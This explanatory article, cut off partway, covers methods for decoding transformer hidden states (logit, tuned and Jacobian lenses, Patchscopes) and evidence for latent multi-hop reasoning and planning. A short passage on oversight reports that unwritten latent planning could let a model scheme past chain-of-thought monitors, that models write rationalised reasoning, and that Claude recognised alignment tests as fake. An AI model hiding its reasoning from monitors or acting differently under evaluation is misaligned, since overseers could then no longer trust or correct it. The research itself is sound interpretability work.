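# Detecting latent multi-hop reasoning and lookahead by decoding intermediate tokens

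## Hidden states, two-hop questions and lookahead

A language model writes its text one piece at a time, and it can go through intermediate steps that never appear in that text. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model may internally compute "spider" but output only "8". When it completes a rhyming poem, it may represent the rhyme word well before the end of the line. Researchers look for such steps by translating the model's internal vectors into words from its vocabulary. Finding "spider" midway through the computation is evidence of latent multi-hop reasoning, and finding the rhyme word early is evidence of lookahead. The strength of this evidence depends on how these models work.

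### Tokens, layers and token positions

The models are transformers, the neural network design behind almost all current chatbots. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector called its embedding, which is a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest version of GPT-2. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (48 in that version). In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. The layer adds the results to the vectors rather than overwriting them.

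Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual stream*. For one token position it looks like this:

h_n = e + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n

Here e is the embedding and u_k is what layer k added. The vector h_n is the *hidden state* at that position after layer n, and there is one for every position and layer. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" has eleven words, so if each is a single token, a model with 34 layers computes 374 hidden states before it outputs anything. Information only travels forward through the text, so the hidden states at "animal" can't depend on the words "that spins webs", and "webs" is the earliest position at which the model has the whole description.

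After the last layer, the model normalises (rescales) the hidden state at the last position and multiplies it by the *unembedding*, a matrix that gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and a sampling rule picks a token. That token is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again for the next token.

The *logit lens* applies a model's unembedding to an intermediate hidden state. Training fits the unembedding to the final hidden state, so it is not guaranteed to give meaningful results on earlier ones. In *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post, the blogger nostalgebraist found that it mostly worked on GPT-2. Decoding the earliest layers gave nonsense, or words of roughly the right kind. By the middle of the network, decoding often gave a good guess at the next token, and the later layers refined it. More generally, a *lens*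 is any method that turns an intermediate hidden state into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens.

The logit lens depends on intermediate layers representing information in much the same way as the final layer. A network that did the same computation as GPT-2 but rotated its vectors arbitrarily at every layer would hold the same information at each stage, but the unembedding would turn its intermediate states into gibberish. According to nostalgebraist, two features of transformers make such rotations less likely. First, each layer adds to its input, so leaving the input alone is the easy default, and a direction that means one thing after layer 20 tends to mean the same thing after layer 21. Second, developers usually train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But these are only tendencies, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from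 Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It also reports that even where the lens seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently.

### A question made of two facts

A *two-hop question* asks about something that it only describes. To complete the prompt about legs, a person puts together two facts: the animal that spins webs is the spider, and a spider has eight legs. The spider is the *bridge entity*. It links the two facts, and it appears nowhere in the question. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write such a question as one function inside another, r2(r1(e1)). For the spider that comes to:

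legs(spinner(webs)) = legs(spider) = 8

The first hop is to work out the inner function, and the second is to work out the outer one. Yang and colleagues give the example of the mother of the singer of "Superstition", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. By their definition, a model performs latent multi-hop reasoning if it identifies the bridge entity internally and then uses its knowledge of that entity to complete the prompt.

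Decoding the hidden states may reveal steps that don't appear in the text, which contains only the prompt and then "8". When researchers at Anthropic ran this prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, "spider" appeared among the decoded words at intermediate layers. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, reports results for a close variant ("FACT: the animal that spins webs has") on Gemma-3-4b, a small open model with 34 layers. With the logit lens, the lower layers give tentative completions such as "been" and "not". The words "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, a newer method that corrects for changes between layers, "spiders" is already visible at layer 21, ranks first at layers 22 to 24, and is replaced by words like "legs" and "claws" at layer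 25. Both lenses decode the same hidden states, so the layer at which the bridge entity seems to appear depends partly on the lens.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the final answer often becomes decodable as early as the bridge entities, or earlier, although one would expect the bridge entities to come first if the model took the hops in order. On four-hop questions to Llama 3, the final entity emerged before the first bridge entity.

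A correct answer alone is weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning. Many sentences mention webs, legs and the number eight together, so a model could learn a *shortcut* that links them without the intermediate step "spider". Yang and colleagues suspect that models combine several routes to an answer, from matching words that often occur together to real multi-hop reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They traced a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin that ran alongside a shortcut, which shows that a model can use both reasoning and memorised associations on the same prompt.

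### Written and unwritten steps

*Latent reasoning* means computing intermediate steps in hidden states without writing them out. A *chain of thought* is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer. In this example, the model would first write that the animal is a spider and then give the number of legs. Once "spider" is a token in the text, the model can process it from the first layer up. Without a chain of thought, both hops have to fit into the layers between the prompt and the answer. If "spider" forms only near the top, there may be too few layers left to look up how many legs a spider has.

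A hidden state can hold far more information than a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts the capacity of a written token at about 15 bits and that of a hidden state of 2,560 16-bit numbers at about 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. These figures don't measure how much of that capacity a model uses for reasoning. Surveys of this field, including *The Latent Space* (2026), also cover models that developers train to reason in vectors instead of words. The spider example needs no such training, since an ordinary model that answers in one token can only represent the intermediate step in its hidden states.

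This matters mainly for oversight. People who supervise AI systems, and the monitoring programs they run, read chains of thought for signs of trouble, but steps the model never writes don't appear there. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting an external monitor. A model can also write its reasoning after making the decision that the reasoning is supposed to explain. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers biased models toward a wrong answer and got chains of thought that rationalised it. The model must have had the answer in some form before it wrote the justification.

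A model's hidden states may show what its written output leaves out. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports sometimes decoding words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Claude models during alignment evaluations, and interprets them as signs that the model recognized the scenario was a test.

### Lookahead and planning

In a two-hop question, the model uses the hidden step to produce the next word, but a model can also prepare for words further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model could produce such a line. It could improvise, writing word by word and picking a rhyme only when it reaches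 the last word, or it could plan, settling on "rabbit" in advance and writing the rest of the line to end on it.

*Lookahead* is a weaker notion than planning. It means only that a hidden state contains information about some token later than the next one. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A trained classifier could probably predict its text many tokens ahead from the hidden states, but the task requires no planning. They therefore set two conditions for planning. The model's representation of a word must cause the model to output that word later, which they call forward planning, and to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning.

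In their simplest case, a model continuing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an", and the choice depends on "accountant", a word it has not written yet. If an internal representation of "accountant" leads the model to write "an" and later "accountant" itself, it satisfies both conditions. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and that representation may be why it writes "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would have written "is" in between whatever the capital was, so this example involves no backward planning.

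The test for the couplet is therefore whether "rabbit" affects the words that lead up to it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku it seems to, because when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the model's internal representation of "rabbit", the line ended with "a powerful habit" and the words before the rhyme changed too. However, they found representations of planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tested much smaller open models, concludes that those models choose the rhyme only when they write it.

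### Represented, decodable, used

For both "spider" and "rabbit", we can ask whether some hidden state represents the item, whether a lens can decode it as a word, and whether the model uses it to produce the output. A yes to one question does not establish a yes to the others, because the answers differ in some experiments.

Researchers often test whether a hidden state represents something by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the item from the hidden state. A probe learns from labelled examples which directions to use, so it can detect information that no lens would show as a word. Lenses rank single tokens, so they have no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to name. The model may also store information in a form unrelated to naming it.

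A model can represent an item and use it even when the expected word doesn't appear in the decoded tokens. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude passages with line breaks at a regular width and let it continue them. Claude broke its own lines at about the right column, so it must have had some measure of their length, but no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long the lines were, and Claude answered "46". When they replaced the decoded forties with sixties inside the model, the answer changed to "65" but the line breaks stayed where they were.

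Conversely, a word can be readable in the lens even when the model's output doesn't depend on it. In the same work, Claude read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and "Spanish" was equally readable whether the task was to continue the passage or to name a famous author who wrote in that language. Swapping the decoded "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish.

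Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, make the same distinction for rhymes. They call a hidden state a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme word from it unusually well, and a "causally active planning site" only if replacing it redirects the rhyme. In the largest models they probed from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the hidden state at the line break met the first criterion. They then replaced it with the hidden state from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B often followed the new rhyme, but the replacement had almost no effect on the other models because they still relied on the last word of the first line.

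Only this kind of intervention, a *causal test*, can settle whether a model uses what a lens or probe finds. When the Anthropic researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's answer to the spider prompt changed from "8" to "6", so it was using "spider" to reach its answer.

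## How hidden states are turned into words

A lens works in two steps. It first converts a hidden state into the form that the final layer uses, and then it applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding. For a hidden state h at layer n, with W_U for the unembedding, that gives

lens_n(h) = softmax(W_U norm(f_n(h)))

which is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ only in the map f_n. The choice matters a good deal for two-hop questions, since the map can decide whether the bridge entity or the final answer comes out on top.

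### The logit lens

The logit lens applies no map to the hidden state, so f_n(h) = h and the reading is softmax(W_U norm(h)). In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Nora Belrose and colleagues describe this reading as what the model would output if its later layers added nothing to h.

A toy model shows how this can go wrong. Its hidden states have just two numbers, its vocabulary has three tokens, and we ignore normalisation. The hidden state at some middle layer is (0.2, 1.5). We score each token by multiplying its row of the unembedding with the hidden state, number by number, and adding up the results.

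| Token | Unembedding row | Score for (0.2, 1.5) | Score for (1.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| eight | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| the | (−1, −1) | −1.7 | −1.7 |

The logit lens gives the scores in the third column. Softmax turns them into 76% for "eight", 21% for "spider" and 3% for "the", so the model appears to have its answer already. This reading is wrong if the later layers swap the two numbers in the hidden state before the unembedding, because the 1.5 moves to first place, where it counts towards "spider". A lens that corrects for the swap would score (1.5, 0.2) instead and give "spider" the 76%. A researcher could not detect the mistake from the logit lens reading alone, because "eight" is a sensible word to find there.

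The logit lens can also mislead when the coordinates agree. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and a lens that leaves it out gives the unembedding a kind of vector it doesn't normally receive. Belrose and colleagues measured the effect by averaging each token's probability over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output. The two averages should match, but on GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers (in KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another). By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits. The logit lens therefore favours some words at a given layer whatever the prompt. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top word in more than half of the layers was often the input token,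 such as "webs" for the hidden state at "webs".

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer:

TunedLens_n(h) = LogitLens(A_n h + b_n)

The matrix A_n can rotate, stretch or swap coordinates, and the constant vector b_n represents what the later layers add on average. In the toy case, A_n would be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two numbers, and b_n would be zero.

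Belrose and colleagues initialize A_n and b_n so that the map changes nothing, then train them on ordinary text while keeping the model fixed. They adjust the map to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution at each position. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The maps are fairly small because the lens uses the model's own unembedding. For the largest GPT-2, A_n has 2.56 million entries (1,600 × 1,600), whereas training a new unembedding would require about 80 million per layer.

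The lens is trained to match the model's final output rather than the actual next word in the text, so training does not push it to learn facts about language that the model itself lacks. At every depth, its readings are closer to the final output than the logit lens's, and they are much less biased towards particular words. When Belrose and colleagues removed from the hidden states the directions that the lens depends on most, this tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

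But this training target is a poor fit for two-hop questions. When the model answers "8" to the spider prompt, the lens has the lowest loss if it shows "8" at every layer, and showing "spider" at any layer increases the loss. The lens can also rank a likely number first before the model has worked out the answer, because the question's wording implies a small number and a trained map can use that cue. A lens fitted to the final output can therefore fail to show the intermediate step even when the hidden state represents it.

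In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared the tuned lens with the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt with the bridge entity Mars and the answer "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward (layers are numbered from 0 to 100 by relative depth), while the Jacobian lens ranked "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". Bridge entities sometimes appeared in the tuned lens, but they ranked below the predicted output. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and almost all of its advantage over the logit lens came from b_n, which is the same for every input. An answer's early appearance in the tuned lens is therefore weak evidence that the model has computed it by that layer.

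### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens learns which outputs tend to follow a hidden state, while the Jacobian lens measures how the output changes when the hidden state changes. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which number i of the final state changes as number j of the earlier state increases. In the toy case, the final state is the earlier one with its two numbers swapped, so the Jacobian has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). This is the correction we want, and finding it takes no training.

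The Jacobian of a single prompt isn't enough, though. Suppose that on the spider prompt the later layers exchange the two numbers and also look up how many legs a spider has, which adds twice the "spider" number to the "eight" number. The Jacobian for this prompt has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 2). Applied to (0.2, 1.5), it gives (1.5, 3.2), and "eight" comes first again. Now average over a hundred prompts of which only this one asks about legs, while the others involve just the exchange. The 2 shrinks to 0.02, the corrected state is (1.5, 0.23), and "spider" comes first. Averaging keeps the general tendency of a hidden state to make the model say a word, and it dilutes the particular use that one question makes of it. Gurnee and colleagues average for this reason. Their lens is

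J_n = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_n,t

lens_n(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_n h))

where the average runs over prompts, over positions t, and over all target positions t′ from t to the end of the prompt. The later targets matter because a hidden state may represent a word that the model is in no position to say next. After "the animal that spins webs is", the model won't write "spider", but in other contexts a similar state might lead it to write "spider" a few words later, and the average counts that.

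Computing J_n used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text like the model's training data. Each sequence requires one backward pass per coordinate of the final state, but once J_n is computed, reading a hidden state takes one matrix multiplication per layer. With only ten sequences, the method beat the logit lens and the tuned lens on the paper's tests, and more data helped modestly. Including only the current position in the calculation, or only later ones, made little difference.

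The researcher also has to choose the layer at which the derivative ends. The formula above runs to the final layer, and the pseudocode that Gurnee and colleagues published does the same by default. For their own readings of Sonnet 4.5, however, they stopped at the penultimate layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisy. They suspect that the last layer mostly calibrates the next-token prediction and has less to do with meaning. Stopping early amounts to using a logit lens for the last layer, since J_n then leads to the penultimate state and the unembedding applies to it directly. This is a mild assumption for a layer so close to the output, and in their tests the penultimate target was slightly better at recovering intermediate words. Readings made with different targets may not match exactly.

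The Jacobian lens has biases too. It shows which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, averaged over many contexts, so a word can rank high even if the model would never say it in reply to the current prompt. If some content makes the model more likely to say "spider" in one kind of context and less likely in another, the two effects may cancel out in the average. The lens is also a linear approximation based on derivatives, which describe only small changes, so it can miss the effect of a feature that a later layer responds to only above some threshold.

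### Patchscopes

A lens returns a list of tokens. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) gets sentences instead by moving a hidden state into a different prompt and letting the model generate text from there.

To read the hidden state at "webs", a researcher runs the spider prompt and saves that state at, say, layer 15. A second prompt might be "cup → cup; river → river; ?", in which each word is repeated. The researcher runs the model on this prompt up to a chosen layer, replaces the hidden state at "?" with the saved one, and lets the computation continue. If the saved state represents a spider, the model should continue the pattern with "spider". The researcher can vary the second prompt, the position and layer of the insertion, and the model that receives the state, and can also transform the state before inserting it. With a prompt such as "The capital of X is",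 the researcher can use the same procedure to elicit a particular fact about whatever the state inserted at X represents.

The lenses are special cases of this scheme in which the hidden state goes straight to the last layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also count Future Lens, which reads several upcoming tokens from one hidden state, as a configuration of the scheme.

Patchscopes can give sensible results at layers where lenses mostly fail. In one experiment, the second prompt was a list of names with short descriptions, and the inserted state came from the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The state from layers 1 and 2 of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, produced the description "Country in the United Kingdom". The state from layer 4 produced a description of a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort, and the state from layer 6 produced a description of Diana herself, with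 the years of her life. The state at "Wales" apparently included more of the preceding name at later layers.

Computation after the insertion can add information. If we insert a state that represents only "spider" into "The number of legs on X is", the model may well write "eight", because the second run has done the second hop. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that a successful reading doesn't prove that the state stored all of the information in the generated text, so the years of Diana's life might be in the hidden state at layer 6, or the model might have recalled them while writing the description. A successful reading does rule out further help from the original prompt, since the second run has no access to it.

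The second prompt can also interfere. Descriptions of named people and things matched Wikipedia more closely over the first five layers, then slowly got worse. If the researcher inserts the state at a later layer, the earlier layers have already processed the placeholder "x", and the words that follow can still draw on that placeholder. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think this may explain the decline.

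### Scoring a reading

The simplest score is the *rank* of the expected word. In the toy case, the correction moves "spider" from rank 2 in the logit lens to rank 1 and raises its *probability* from 21% to 76%. A word can rank second in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with a probability of only 0.1% if the first word has nearly all the rest. For unspoken steps, rank is usually more informative than probability, since the model isn't about to output the word.

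A *top-k hit* means the word ranks among the first k. Gurnee and colleagues use a version called pass@k, the share of intermediate words that reach the top k in at least one layer at a position chosen beforehand. A hit is weaker evidence when more places are searched. If words were ranked at random in GPT-2's vocabulary, a given word would be in the top ten in about one of every 5,000 readings. The chance of at least one hit would be about 1% over 48 layers at one position, and about 10% over all 528 hidden states of an eleven-token prompt. Real readings are neither random nor independent, so a fairer baseline is how often the same word is a hit on unrelated prompts.

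Many bridge entities have names longer than one token, so researchers often rely on a *first-token match*, counting John Lennon as found if "John" ranks high. But "John" is also the first token of many other names, so a match can be a coincidence.

Researchers usually count a Patchscope as successful if the expected answer appears anywhere in the generated text, which can be a generous standard. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that their method did significantly better than trained probes on six of twelve kinds of facts. It correctly identified a company's chief executive 48% of the time, against 5% for the probe. However, they counted a Patchscope as correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of insertion layer, but counted only one prediction from the probe. The probe also had fewer than 40 examples to learn from on half of the tasks. The comparison shows that one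 can extract such facts without training, but the size of the gap is partly due to the scoring.

Other scores measure agreement with the model's final output. *Precision@1* is the share of cases where the lens and the model have the same top token. *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's final output assigns to the lens's top token, so lower is better. Neither score accounts for intermediate steps.

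### Comparing the methods

The best method depends on the kind of score. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the word-repeating prompt on four open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, using precision@1 and surprisal. From layer 10 upwards, the prompt consistently beat both the logit lens and a simpler version of the tuned lens, which they fitted by linear regression to the final hidden states. Below layer 10, every method did badly, though the tuned lens did slightly better than the others.

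The Jacobian lens does poorly by this standard. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that its readings were further from the model's final output than even the logit lens's through most of the network, while the tuned lens's were the closest at every depth. They consider this a feature of the Jacobian lens rather than a defect. As its inventors, they have an interest in that conclusion, but they also tested the lenses directly on intermediate words.

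For that test they collected six kinds of prompts in which the model has to work out a known intermediate word that appears neither in the prompt nor as the next token. These were two-hop questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with an order of operations, rhyming couplets and texts with a typo. They computed pass@k for a range of k and combined the results into one number per lens, which is 1 if the intermediate word always ranks first. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-hop questions and associations and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on associations and couplets it found almost none of the intermediate words. The next token in those two sets was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token reveals little about the intermediate word.

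They also tested whether the directions that each lens assigns to words affect the model's output. On the two-hop questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions for that word. In Claude models of three sizes, swapping one intermediate word for another also redirected the answer more often with the Jacobian lens's directions than with those of the other lenses.

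The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens depends mostly on depth. In the first third of the network, none of the three lenses gave meaningful readings. Between layers 38 and 58, the Jacobian lens began to show intermediate words that the logit lens largely missed. On the Mars prompt, the logit lens produced only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. From about layer 62, the two lenses gave increasingly similar readings, and in the last few layers all three showed the next token. Gurnee and colleagues still consider the logit lens very useful in practice, and it may well be enough for a researcher who only needs the upper layers.

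These comparisons come from one company's own models, and in an attempt to repeat the result on GPT-2, the logit lens did better at nearly every layer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment, argues that the method is clearly finding something significant inside models, but cautions that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the results are in.

### Long names, early layers and content without a word

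A lens can show only fragments of a word that spans several tokens. The Jacobian lens showed "black" when Claude's hidden states represented blackmail, and only "phot" when they represented photosynthesis. Averaging the scores of all the tokens in a word doesn't help.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a *template lens* for about 12,700 common words. For each word w, they had Claude write passages that lead up to w and stop just before it. They averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages and turned the average into a direction:

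t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average for w, μ is the average over all words, and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states, which records how their coordinates vary together. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. The result is the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to produce w from contexts where it isn't. On 126 multi-hop questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, the Jacobian lens got sharply worse as the names got longer, while the template lens stayed about the same. But the template lens learns from what precedes a word, much as the tuned lens does, and it too sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. It also works only for words listed in advance, and each word requires a few hundred runs of the model.

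Every lens has trouble with early layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the first third of their model's layers contains nothing to verbalise, or whether it contains something but the average Jacobian can't decode it across so many layers. The Diana experiment is some evidence for the second possibility, at least in Vicuna, where a description of the right person came out of layer 6. But the second run may have supplied part of that description, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

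Much of a hidden state may not correspond to any word. At a typical position in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of the Jacobian lens's token directions were active at once. After subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, they accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the hidden states. The rest includes much grammar and bookkeeping, and possibly concepts that the vocabulary has no token for. The part that does decode comes out as a list of words, which doesn't show how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" in one reading show that all three concepts are present, but not that the model is connecting the eight to the spider's legs. At some positions the top tokens make no sense to people, and Gurnee and colleagues can't say whether these are noise, pieces of longer names, or real content that nobody has recognised.

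## What answers without written steps show

Researchers can also test for latent reasoning without a lens. They ask a two-hop question, tell the model to answer without a chain of thought, and check the answer. This works even on commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't see. But the model can get the answer right by using a shortcut, or get it wrong because of how the researchers set up the test.

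### Why a right answer is ambiguous

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model must name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could work out the year and then recall the host. It could also have read many texts that mention both Johansson and the United States, and answer from that link alone. Or it could ignore Johansson and guess the United States, with a fair chance of being right because that country has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other.

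A model can reach the right answer by reasoning through the intermediate steps, using a learned shortcut, or guessing, so no number of right answers can directly show which it did. Researchers can only argue by elimination, using questions for which the model is unlikely to have learned a shortcut and on which guessing rarely works. This argument is weaker if they overlooked another way the model could have found the answer.

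Wrong answers also need a control, because a model that lacks one of the facts, such as Johansson's birth date, will fail whether or not it can chain them. Researchers therefore ask for each fact separately and count only the two-hop questions for which the model gives both correctly. The share of these questions that it still gets wrong is called the compositionality gap.

### Real facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, compared how well 19 models answered two-hop questions with and without a chain of thought. One question was "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" They drew 1,500 questions per model from an existing set of 71,569. To catch guesses, they also asked versions that left out either the first entity or the first relation, and dropped any question that a model could still answer. The models did much better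 with a chain of thought. Many scored zero in most categories when they had to answer directly, though the gap may be narrowing as models grow. Balesni and colleagues don't count the remaining correct answers as proof of reasoning, because a model may have memorised the answer to the complete question, which the incomplete versions can't detect.

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the memorised answers too. They excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training, and chose relations and facts that made guessing hard. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so this filter only approximates what the data contains. Among questions for which a model got each single fact right, the best models answered about 80% correctly when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

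An average over all the questions would hide this difference and depend mostly on how many of each type the test contained. It's not obvious why countries are so much easier. Perhaps models get more practice with them, since ordinary text often relates countries to their capitals, leaders and languages. We also can't tell from the scores whether the models failed to recall the year or recalled it but failed to use it.

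### Chains that run through numbers

Tests from January 2026 use numbers to join facts that have little to do with each other. One question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts are likely to mention Tesla and radon together. Other questions use a number to identify the US state that joined the union in that position, or the person who won a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 plus that number. Three-hop questions add a step, such as finding the state's motto or the winner's birthday.

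The questions have enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and the same holds for the intermediate values. The questions also avoid descriptions that work almost like names, such as "the 17th US president", which appears so often next to "Andrew Johnson" that a question about his birthday would be closer to one hop than two. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge is not a serious problem, at least for this model.

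| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler tokens. Without them, the two-hop scores drop to 17% and 46%. No model did clearly better than chance on four hops. Newer models weren't always better, as Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5.

The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. The tests' author started the model's reply for it, limited the reply to 20 tokens and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning could still have gone undetected. The author puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%, partly because Gemini still failed at four hops, which it should have managed with hidden reasoning.

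A vague memory can also produce right answers. A model that retrieved only that Tesla died in his eighties could pick one of ten elements and be right one time in ten. Such guesses might account for much of GPT-4's 9.7%. Gemini's 60% is too high for that, so it must usually have retrieved something close to the exact number, or else used a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

Many of these questions also have a year as the bridge entity, which the model must calculate by addition. The 5% that Yang and colleagues found for years may therefore reflect the models of 2024 more than any fixed limit, though the two tests differ in their questions and prompts.

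In a related test, models were much less accurate when they had to use a result than when they only had to compute it. Asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it was right 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. A model can recall both numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum, so the lookup has to fit into the remaining layers and token positions.

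GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026, is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-hop questions without a chain of thought. In one set of published examples, Sol does badly on every question, while Astra does well on some, passably on others and badly on the rest. The examples were hand-picked, so we can't infer from them how large the difference is on a typical question.

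### Invented facts

Researchers can't be sure which real facts a model has already read. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented 693 triplets for an imaginary saga, each containing a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and Hay is the bridge entity. No model could have learned a link between Russ and Showing before the experiment.

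They then fine-tuned four finished models, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, by training them further on the new facts. For 450 triplets, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with a chain of thought. This encouraged the models to learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the data contained only the single facts, in separate documents, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 wordings of each question and answer, the training data came to 68,580 examples.

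All four models learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also measured the loss, which would have revealed even a slight preference for the right city. Throughout training, it was nearly identical to the loss with the answers shuffled among the questions. Training on the facts that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing apparently did not make "Showing" a more likely answer.

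Balesni and colleagues first suspected that the model stored its facts in the wrong order. If Llama looks up birthplaces in layer 10 and spouses in layer 20, then by the time it has found Hay, it has already passed the layer where it could look up her birthplace. They tested this by training layers 0 to 12 on the spouses, then layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and finally all layers on the two-hop questions. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Order was unlikely to be the whole explanation, because facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, so the models would have answered about half of the questions.

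### Training the bridge entity to be readable

Their next attempt used the logit lens as a training target. Ordinary training rewards Llama for answering "Showing" but is indifferent to how it got there. Balesni and colleagues added a second loss that rewarded it for representing "Hay" along the way:

y = W_U norm(h)

L_aux = −log softmax(y)[bridge entity]

L = L_LM + c · L_aux

h is the hidden state after layer 10 of Llama's 32, at the last token of the words that describe the bridge entity. In "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", that token is "spouse". The first line is the logit lens. L_aux is zero when the lens gives "Hay" a probability of 100%, and it grows as that probability falls. L_LM is the ordinary training loss, and c is the weight of the added term. Every invented name was a single token, so the lens always had an entry for the right spouse. The researchers chose layer 10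 and c = 0.01 after trying several layers and weights.

They also tried a variant that rewarded h for pointing in the same direction as the embedding of "Hay", with c = 0.1. The model would receive the name in this form if it appeared in the text, so later layers might use it more easily.

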